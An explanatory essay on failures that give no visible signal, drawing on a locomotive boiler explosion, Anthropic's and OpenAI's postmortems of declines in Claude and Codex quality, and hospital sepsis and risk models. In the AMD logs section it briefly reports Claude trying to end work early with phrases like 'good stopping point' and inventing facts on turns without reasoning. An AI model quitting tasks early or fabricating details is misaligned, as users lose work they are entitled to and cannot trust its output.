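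After the accident, investigators reassembled the water glass and used a hose to change the water level, with no steam pressure in the boiler. The glass responded immediately. This fits the calculation, although the explosion may also have blown some soft scale out of the passages. An inspector who tested this glass on a cold boiler might well have passed it.

To check the glass properly, the operator closes the lower valve while the boiler is under pressure, blows the glass empty through a drain, closes the drain and reopens the lower valve. Water should return at once, and a slow return suggests a blockage. The operator then repeats the check with the upper valve to test each connection separately. Federal rules required crews to blow out the glass before every trip but did not describe how. Neither fireman could demonstrate the correct method. The helper engineer, who also ran steam locomotives,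 thought the purpose was only to clean the glass.

A steady gauge may still be working. Some locomotives have dampeners that smooth the reading, and water surges less when a locomotive is standing still. But when a reading should vary and doesn't, the operator has reason to test the instrument before trusting it.

### One cause, several failures

Regulators had required both a water glass and gauge cocks so that one could back up the other. At Gettysburg, neglected scale disabled most of both. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason.

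Suppose 5% of locomotives have neglected boilers, and each water indicator on those locomotives has a 50% chance of being blocked. On the other 95%, the chance is 1%. The average chance across all locomotives is 3.45%. An engineer who knew only that average, and assumed that the indicators failed independently, would badly underestimate the chance that every indicator on a locomotive is blocked at once.

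| Indicators, all blocked at once | Assuming independence | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.12% | 1.26% |
| Three | 0.004% | 0.63% |

Because of the shared cause, adding a third indicator only halves the risk, although it appears to cut it 29-fold. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the neglected boilers.

The NTSB recommended an additional water glass, or a water column, a fitting that keeps a false head from distorting the readings. It accepted that poor maintenance could eventually plug any number of devices, but called the chance of all of them being plugged at once "remote". That is true of a well-kept boiler but less convincing for one like 1278, where the same scale had reached nearly everything. A second glass still helps, because scale is unlikely to affect both equally, and a crew that sees two different levels knows that at least one is wrong.

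The Federal Railroad Administration later required two water glasses and made gauge cocks optional, partly because few operators still knew how to use them. It did not adopt the NTSB's proposal for documented water-treatment programs, which would have addressed the scale itself. Its advisers thought regular boiler washing was better, and the existing rule already required that.

Another option is a fusible plug, which does not depend on water flowing through a narrow passage to a gauge. The plug is screwed into the crown sheet and contains a ring of metal that melts at 500 to 575°F. A crown sheet covered with water stays near 400°F, so the ring melts only when the sheet overheats. Steam then sprays onto the fire and alerts the crew. Scale can affect the plug too, and the rules require regular cleaning. Locomotive 1278 had no fusible plugs.

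### Five conditions for a good tell-tale

The staybolt hole and the Gettysburg instruments suggest five conditions that a good tell-tale should meet.

1. The failure drives the signal. A crack in a staybolt opens the path through which the water escapes. The Gettysburg firemen judged that their feed pump was working by the sound and movement of its rod, but the rod can keep moving when little or no water reaches the boiler.

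2. The signal starts where the failure starts. The hole in a staybolt crosses the place where most cracks form. On 1278, the front of the crown sheet failed first, while the glass and the gauge cocks were at the back, where a false head could raise the water.

3. The signal differs plainly from normal operation. A dry bolt head and one spurting water are hard to confuse. The engineer of 1278 usually kept the glass between a third and half full, so a false reading of half full looked like any other day.

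4. The signal comes while there is still margin. A tell-tale can leak while the cracked bolt still carries part of its load and its neighbors are sound. A fusible plug melts at about the temperature at which firebox steel begins to weaken. At Gettysburg, by the time the second fireman turned the pump back on, it was too late to save the crown sheet.

5. People can detect when the signal itself is blocked. The ordinary drilled staybolt is weakest here, because a blocked hole and a sound bolt can look the same. A probe can settle the question for a staybolt, and blowing down the glass can settle it for a water gauge, but only if someone knows how to do the test and actually does it.

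## Two declines in Claude's quality, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has investigated two periods in which Claude gave worse answers while the service kept running, one in August and September 2025 and the other in March and April 2026. Its published accounts describe six causes in enough detail to compare each with a cracking staybolt. Stray Thai and Chinese characters revealed one cause, and usage limits that ran out quickly suggested another. Users had little evidence of the other four except the answers themselves.

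### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Anthropic runs each version of Claude on many servers, and software called a load balancer spreads requests among them. In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that from August 5, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On August 29, a routine change to the load balancer sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4.

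The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. One user could get poor answers for a whole conversation while a colleague noticed nothing, so Anthropic received contradictory complaints. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was rare on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

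A misrouted request received a normal, well-formed reply. Nothing in the reply identified the server, so even a user who suspected a problem could not have traced it.

### Stray characters and a masked fault

Claude writes text by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then picking one at random, favoring the probable ones. On August 25, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English found the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of the reply. Others got obvious syntax errors in code.

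Of the six causes, this one came closest to a leaking staybolt. The corrupted choice of tokens itself produced the stray characters, so a user could see that something was wrong without knowing the right answer. But the same fault could presumably also have produced a wrong English word, which would have looked ordinary.

The fault also lasted less time than the misrouting, affecting Sonnet 4 for eight days, while requests were misrouted for 30. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice that appears to describe the same fault and puts the decline in Opus 4.1, a larger Claude model, at 56.5 hours. The notice mentions lower intelligence, malformed responses and trouble using tools, but not foreign characters, so the characters may not have led engineers to the fault.

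Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process for server software. Such a test needs no labels. If a fault put stray characters into one reply in 10,000, and a healthy model never produced them, a run of 30,000 replies would have a 95% chance of containing at least one affected reply. In practice, the test would have to allow for replies that should contain Thai, such as translations.

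The remaining fault of 2025 had been present for months before it did any noticeable harm. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token even when they were set to always choose it. This happened because the model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. In a simplified example, a probability of 0.4010 rounds to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. If one step sets a cutoff at 0.4010 and another compares the rounded number with it, the most probable token falls below the cutoff and is dropped. Engineers added a workaround.

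On August 26, 2025, Anthropic's engineers installed new code that fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chip was processing together and how the model was set up. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

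The workaround had acted like the second shaft in Nowlan and Heap's elevator controls, which keeps the aircraft flying normally after the first has failed. This was unplanned, so nobody knew that removing the workaround was dangerous. Anthropic rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5, a small Claude model, on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports that fitted the fault. It could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution. It then switched to the exact method, which turned out to be much faster than it had once been.

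### Why the evaluations missed it

Before each release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers check some answers by hand, and tries the new software on a small group of users. It says these evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

A calculation shows how hard the early misrouting would have been to detect. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of test items correctly and the wrong server lowers that by 20 points. These are assumptions, since Anthropic published neither figure. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points. To compare a healthy system with a faulty one, the number of test items needed in each group is approximately

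n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the normal accuracy and d is the drop, both written as fractions. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. The table also gives the slightly larger numbers that result from allowing for the greater variability of scores at the lower accuracy.

| Requests affected | Drop in accuracy | Items per group | Allowing for greater variability |
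|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 980,000 | about 984,000 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | about 2,450 | about 2,590 |
| 100% | 20 points | about 63 | about 79 |

Because the formula squares the drop, detecting a fault that is twenty times as common takes only one four-hundredth as many items. In early August, almost no practical evaluation would have detected the misrouting from an overall score. By the worst hour, a practical evaluation could have detected it, but only if the test went through the same load balancer as the public's requests. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server would have missed the fault, however many items it contained.

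The last row is for testing the faulty group of servers separately, which would take about 80 items because no healthy servers dilute the result. The operator has to think of dividing the servers that way, but doesn't have to know in advance which group is faulty. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, so routing mistakes should at least affect the evaluations too.

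Much of the difficulty comes from randomness in Claude's answers. If Claude, when working properly, always gave the same answer to the same question, an operator could repeat old questions and look for any change. On the assumptions above, repeating about 1,000 questions would give an 80% chance of finding at least one newly wrong answer, even if only 0.8% of requests were affected.

Anthropic also attributes the late detection to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. Claude might write a faulty line of code, run the program, see the error and correct it. An evaluation that scores only the finished program records a success, though the user has waited longer. If Claude repaired nine out of ten of the extra mistakes, the drop in the final score would be a tenth as large, and detecting it would take a hundred times as many test items, or roughly 245,000 per group instead of 2,450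 in the worst hour. Counting how often Claude repairs its own work could reveal the fault earlier, because that number would rise while the score stayed nearly level.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 decline came from the harness, the surrounding software that sets a model's instructions, memory, tools and effort. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not developers who called Claude directly through Anthropic's API.

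| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Effort controls how much reasoning Claude does before it answers or acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning could make Claude Code look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a Claude Code dialog, but users had no easy way to see how much it worsened results on their own work. Most kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the alternatives more prominent. After more complaints, Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong tradeoff.

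The deletion bug, a true software fault, erased Claude's earlier reasoning from Claude Code sessions. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was partway through using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

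Anthropic had introduced the clearing to reduce the processing needed when a user returned to an old session. Its servers keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, which they can reuse as long as the earlier text stays the same. After an hour of inactivity the copy is gone, and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* gives an extreme example from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, in which the first message on returning to a 900,000-token conversation uses up a significant part of a customer's allowance. The bug made this problem worse because each deletion changed the earlier text, so the cached copy no longer matched and the servers had to reprocess part of the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits unusually fast.

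The deletions that damaged Claude's work also used up users' allowances. Like a leaking bolt, the shrinking allowance was a sign users could see without knowing whether any answer was correct. But limits also drain when people take on bigger tasks, and *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently tightened its limits at peak hours. Anthropic was in a better position than its customers to notice the bug. After a returning user's first message, most of the conversation should be back in the cache, so a session that missed the cache turn after turn would have pointed directly to the bug.

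An unrelated change in how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. An internal experiment with message queuing also made the bug harder to reproduce. The code had already passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. Once engineers were looking for the cause, they took more than a week to find and confirm it.

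Anthropic calls a session left idle for an hour a "corner case". Such sessions are common at work, though they may be rare in tests, which usually start new sessions. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

The brevity instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses, and to 100 words in a final response unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

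That figure is hard to evaluate, partly because Anthropic did not publish the size of the test. If the figure means a drop of three percentage points from a normal score of 80%, detecting it reliably would take about 2,800 items per group by the formula above. The drop could also be a chance result, since a company that runs 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models dropped, and withdrawing one line of instructions had little downside even if the alarm was false.

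### What one team's logs showed

On April 2, while the deletion bug was still active, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public complaint that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. She and her collaborator Ben Vanik had been running dozens of Claude sessions at once to write low-level software, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Vanik posted the text of the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) and said Claude had produced it from his own logs.

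The analysis covers 6,852 session files from four projects, dated January 30 to April 1. They contain 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading, searching or editing a file) and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. The main finding is that Claude increasingly edited code without reading much of it first.

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
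| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Any team could calculate reads per edit from its own logs. It is a plausible proxy for quality, since a programmer who changes a file without reading it can easily break something nearby. The rise in interruptions suggests that the user was also seeing more mistakes.

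But the team's work was changing at the same time. Vanik ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February and five to ten or more in March, spread over ten projects. New projects may need fewer reads per edit, and someone supervising ten sessions may interrupt more. There is also much less data from the early period. Its 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of its total, which implies about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the last period.

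Two other figures in the analysis are weaker. Vanik wrote a script to catch phrases such as "good stopping point", with which Claude tried to end work early. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before that date. But he added each phrase in response to a specific incident, and says he had no need for the script earlier, so the zero may only mean that it wasn't running. The cost comparison cannot be right, because it lists 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model, and each prompt normally needs at least one request. The reported 80-fold rise in requests from February to March is therefore probably far too high.

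The postmortem supports the analysis in part. Lower effort could well make Claude read less before editing, and the deletion bug fits the complaints of forgetfulness. InfoQ concludes that the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic gave. The dates fit less well, because reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before any of the three changes. The ratio then fell more slowly, to 1.6 by the end of March, and the brevity instruction came after the logs end. The postmortem can therefore explain only the later and smaller part of the decline.

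The analysis attributes the whole decline to shorter reasoning. Each block of reasoning carries a coded signature, and the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.971 where both were available. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 late in the month. In a reply, Boris Cherny objected that Claude Code had begun to hide reasoning from users, and that Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for a lack of reasoning. This change may have distorted the March figures, but the logs still contained all the reasoning in late February.

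Cherny also offered an explanation for the February drop. On February 9, Claude Code had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn. The timing of this change matches the logs better than anything in the postmortem. Cherny said Anthropic had evaluated the change carefully and that it usually worked better than a fixed reasoning allowance.

Later evidence suggests that it sometimes failed. Cherny read five transcripts from a user who had complained and found that every request had used high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Anthropic's postmortem does not list the missing reasoning as a cause.

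Turns without reasoning are easy to log and need no labels, so they could serve as a warning sign. But five transcripts chosen because something went wrong are not enough to judge how reliable that sign would be. Claude may also skip reasoning on thousands of easy turns and get them right, which would make the sign common in normal operation.

The analysis also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy hours, but this is its weakest inference. The result for the best hour, 1 a.m. Pacific time, is based on only 13 blocks, and adaptive thinking would make reasoning more variable regardless of server load. Anthropic has repeatedly denied lowering quality to cope with demand. Users cannot confirm that from their own logs, and they need other methods to check from outside which model a provider is running.

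### User reports as a detector

In both years, users noticed the decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. Unlike one-time users, regular users remember how well the model used to do the same kind of work. Programmers can spot a decline especially easily because bad code often fails when they run it.

Complaints are still a noisy signal. Suppose a company normally gets 1,000 a day, and a request that hits a fault is three times as likely to produce one. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the daily total rises to 1,016. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 32 in either direction, so nobody would notice the increase. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the total rises to 1,320, which is easy to notice. This roughly matches what happened in 2025. Anthropic could not distinguish the early August reports from normal variation. Complaints jumped on August 29, the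 day of the load-balancer change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

Many waves of complaints also occur when nothing is wrong with the model. Willison thought the Opus 4.1 incident notable because reports of declining models often turn out to be unfounded. The boiler regulations can treat any leak as a sign of a broken bolt because sound bolts don't leak, but a company that treated every angry post as a sign of a fault would constantly be reversing changes.

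According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Its executives then attributed the problems to changes the company had announced. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions before Anthropic published its postmortem on April 23, 2026.

Outside measurements were inconclusive. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security company, found vulnerabilities in 52% of the tasks it gave to Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Both figures could be accurate, because Kennedy's combined defects, security problems and task completion, while Veracode's covered only vulnerabilities and compared different models.

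Complaints are also hard to trace. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so an angry post may describe a failure that nobody at the company can examine. Some failures also happen when nobody is watching. InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter who pointed out that a person working with Claude can notice a drop in quality and adjust, while in an automated process the drop may not become apparent until several tasks later.

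### Codex and later incidents

OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex, its rival to Claude Code. Users reported a decline around September 2025, although OpenAI saw no immediate sign of one in its own use or its main product statistics. Its investigation, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025), found several small causes but no single large one. For example, some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it.

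The team found the hardware problem partly by testing each hardware type separately, which requires few test items, as the table above shows. It also built statistical models of how many users stayed from hour to hour, which gave the test results some support. A new feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact machine that had handled it. Complaints to Anthropic could now reveal the location of a fault, as a leaking staybolt does automatically.

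One of the Codex faults had a visible symptom much like Claude's. A bug in how the system restricted token choice made the model switch languages mid-answer. In OpenAI's example, an English explanation of some code turns into Korean. The team estimated that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, and user reports confirmed its connection to the language switches. Both companies have now found that a fault in token selection can produce text in the wrong language, which suggests that Anthropic's test for unexpected characters would be useful elsewhere.

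OpenAI's investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a change released on October 1, 2025 that was still present when OpenAI published its findings on October 31. Programs started by Codex received different environment variables (settings passed to a program when it starts) from those in the user's terminal. There was no obvious error message, and Fitch writes that "the system just quietly falls back". He reported the cause on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release. His account links the fault to slow and inconsistent behavior but does not establish that the model's answers got worse.

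Claude Code had another brief fault in January 2026. In a discussion of a public tracker that appeared to give Claude 50 programming tasks a day, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, said that a harness problem introduced on January 26 had been reversed on January 28. A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks, recommended using 300 tasks and running them five to ten times a day. At 80% accuracy, a daily score from 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 11 points. With 300 tasks and ten runs, the margin would be about 1.4 points if the runs are independent. The tracker would have collected only 100 results during a two-day fault, enough to reveal only a large drop.

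OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got worse in Codex for about 48 hours in May 2026. AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that the head of Codex announced fixes for two issues but did not say what the issues were. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anything other than complaints revealed the issues.

In June, Codex users' limits also drained too fast, some after a single message. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) lists several overlapping causes, including automatic code reviews that ran too often, failed tasks that kept retrying, and errors in the usage count. None of these necessarily made Codex's answers worse. Fast-draining limits can show that something is wrong, but they don't identify the fault, since they appeared with a quality fault at Anthropic and with billing and background-task faults at OpenAI.

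Faults that produce errors are much easier to find. On November 27, 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began failing more often than usual. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists both the first notice and the identification of the cause at 10:34 UTC, and the announcement of a fix at 10:40. The errors may have started somewhat earlier, but the misrouting of August 2025 continued for 30 days, and every misrouted request returned an answer.

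## Hospital prediction models whose errors go unseen

Programmers noticed Claude's declines because bad code often fails when they run it. A hospital's warning model gives its users much less evidence of its errors, because it produces no alert when it misses a patient, just as it produces none for most other patients.

### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

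*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), a study in JAMA Internal Medicine, compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model updated its score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. They identified sepsis from federal surveillance criteria, or from diagnosis codes combined with signs of inflammation and organ failure. Their totals give this table:

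| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases, a measure called sensitivity, and missed the other 67%. Its AUC in the study, the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, was 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the federal institute that supported the research, puts Epic's own figures at the equivalent of 0.77 to 0.83.

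The lack of an alert lowered the chance of sepsis only from 6.6% to 5.4%. A nurse who assumed that patients without an alert did not have sepsis would have been right about 95% of the time, but assuming the same of every patient would have been right about 93% of the time.

Staff had few opportunities to notice individual misses. When a doctor recognized sepsis without an alert, the patient got antibiotics and nobody had a reason to look up the model's score. False alarms were much easier to see, since seven out of eight stays with an alert involved no sepsis. Useful alerts were rare. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert. The review of records revealed failures that had gone uncounted in ordinary use, as the drilling did in Lawes's boiler trial.

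The study shows that the model performed poorly but not that it declined, because it covers ten months at one health system and does not compare the model with its earlier results there. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures could have existed from the first day, because Epic tested the model on other patients and defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he objects to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and, in his view, was too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

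### Later tests and a second version

Some of the first version's apparent skill came from the doctors, because its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. The model broke the first condition for a good tell-tale, that the failure should cause the signal, because the doctor's suspicion was causing it.

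Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

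Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It combines many decision trees, and each health system can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The first version ran unseen in the background, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients.

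The second version performed better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. Epic told the researchers that 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

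Even the better model can miss cases in ways a hospital might not notice. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases, and staff might have welcomed having fewer alerts.

The model also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, and the study excluded them. If those cases count as misses, the model detected about 42% of Michigan's cases at the 60% threshold.

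### A decline in a national risk score

Showing that a model has declined requires comparing its performance over time. The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which provides health care to US veterans, uses a model called Care Assessment Needs (CAN) to rank more than 5 million veterans by their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined the version that the VA trained on records from 2016 and began using in January 2019. The study recalculated the model's scores for several years and compared them with what happened to the patients.

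The table shows results for veterans whom the model ranked in the top tenth for risk.

| Scores from the end of | Veterans hospitalized or dead within 90 days | Sensitivity | Correct share of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | about 48% | 18.3% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 48.0% | 14.3% |

Between 2019 and 2020, while the model was in use, the share of veterans in its top tenth of risk scores who went on to be hospitalized or die fell by 1.4 percentage points. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this drop added 7,122 false positives and that the model identified 3,534 fewer of the veterans who had those outcomes.

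Part of the fall would have happened even if the model had ranked veterans as well as before. It always flags the tenth of veterans it ranks highest, so when fewer veterans are hospitalized or die, more of those it flags must be false positives. With 2019's sensitivity and 2020's lower rate of hospitalization or death, about 14.9% of the flagged veterans would have been flagged correctly. The lower rate therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the drop. The rest comes from the fall in sensitivity, which could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.9 percentage points to a gain of 0.3. The larger fall since 2016 comes almost entirely from the lower rate.

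Whatever caused the decline, care managers working through the list spent more of their effort on veterans who did not need it. They could not have detected this from the list, because even a useless model would put a tenth of veterans in the top tenth every week.

The pandemic probably explains much of the change. Some veterans ill enough to have gone into the hospital in 2019 may have stayed home in 2020. Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 of the model's inputs, including office visits and telehealth use, mostly from 2019 to 2020. But retraining the model without those inputs did not reduce the decline.

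*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed another model, which predicts blood-culture results, from October 2021 to September 2022 and found no sign of decline. The model's AUC averaged 0.78, in line with earlier tests. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, although its training data had no COVID-19 cases.

A model can also keep ranking patients correctly while its probabilities become wrong. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of acute kidney injury models in which this happened. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed it.

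### Labels that come late or that treatment changes

The VA has to wait 90 days to learn whether a CAN prediction was right. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of a model that predicts death within six months. If such a model began to fail in January, the first complete set of labels would not arrive until July, and doctors would have used its predictions in the meantime.

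Waiting for patients' outcomes does not reveal a model's true accuracy if treatment changes those outcomes. Suppose 100 patients are heading for kidney failure, and a model flags 60 of them along with 140 patients who are in no danger. If treatment prevents kidney failure in half of the 60, the records show only 70 cases, of which the model flagged 30. Its sensitivity appears to be 43% instead of 60%, and 15% of its alerts appear correct instead of 30%, and both figures would be lower still if the treatment worked better.

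Sepsis labels can also miss real cases, which can make a model look more sensitive than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics around the time the patient's organs began to fail. Suppose ten patients have sepsis and the model flags six, all of whom get cultures and antibiotics. Doctors recognize and treat two of the other four, but nobody treats the last two for infection. The records omit those two, whom both the model and the doctors missed, and show eight cases, six of them flagged, for a sensitivity of 75% instead of 60%.

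A false alert can also lead to treatment that makes it look correct. If a patient's organs are failing for a reason other than sepsis, a doctor may respond to the alert by taking cultures and starting antibiotics as a precaution. The patient then meets the definition of sepsis, so the false alarm counts as correct.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They think the second had a limited effect on their results because the rate of recorded sepsis stayed close to its historical level, and because the new model replaced an older alarm without other changes to how staff worked. This reasoning does not cover patients who were never treated.

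One way to get cleaner labels is a silent trial, in which staff do not see the model's predictions about current patients, so the predictions cannot influence treatment. A silent trial is easiest to run before a model goes into use. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

### Two worlds with the same data

When labels are missing or unreliable, a hospital cannot always detect a decline from the model's inputs and predictions alone. A small example shows why.

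A model uses each patient's test results on admission to predict who will need intensive care within a week. It flags 200 of 1,000 patients. In World A, the model works well. In World B, the same patients arrive with the same test results, but after admission a new treatment helps most of the flagged patients, and an infection spreads among patients who had looked healthy.

| | Flagged patients who need intensive care | Unflagged patients who need it | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
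|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 120 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 88% | 75% |
| World B | 30 of 200 | 130 of 800 | 70% | 19% |

The inputs are identical, so the predictions are too. An alarm that uses only inputs and predictions must therefore behave the same way in both worlds. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm in World A, it has a 5% chance of detecting the failure in World B. Data on a million more patients would not help. Examining the model's confidence or internal activity would not help either, since the model computes those from the same inputs. Even the total number of patients in intensive care is the same in both worlds, at 160.

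The difference between the worlds is concept drift, which Guan and colleagues call concept shift. Their example is a new clinical guideline that changes the diagnosis for patients with identical test results.

Known outcomes for fewer than 80 patients from each world would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula applied earlier to Claude's evaluations.

Real changes will rarely be this well hidden. The new treatment would appear in medication records, and the infection in later blood tests. A monitor with access to those records could tell the worlds apart, but the difference alone would not show that the predictions had become worse. The argument also does not apply to faults in the model or its software, which can change the predictions, as Claude's misrouted requests did.

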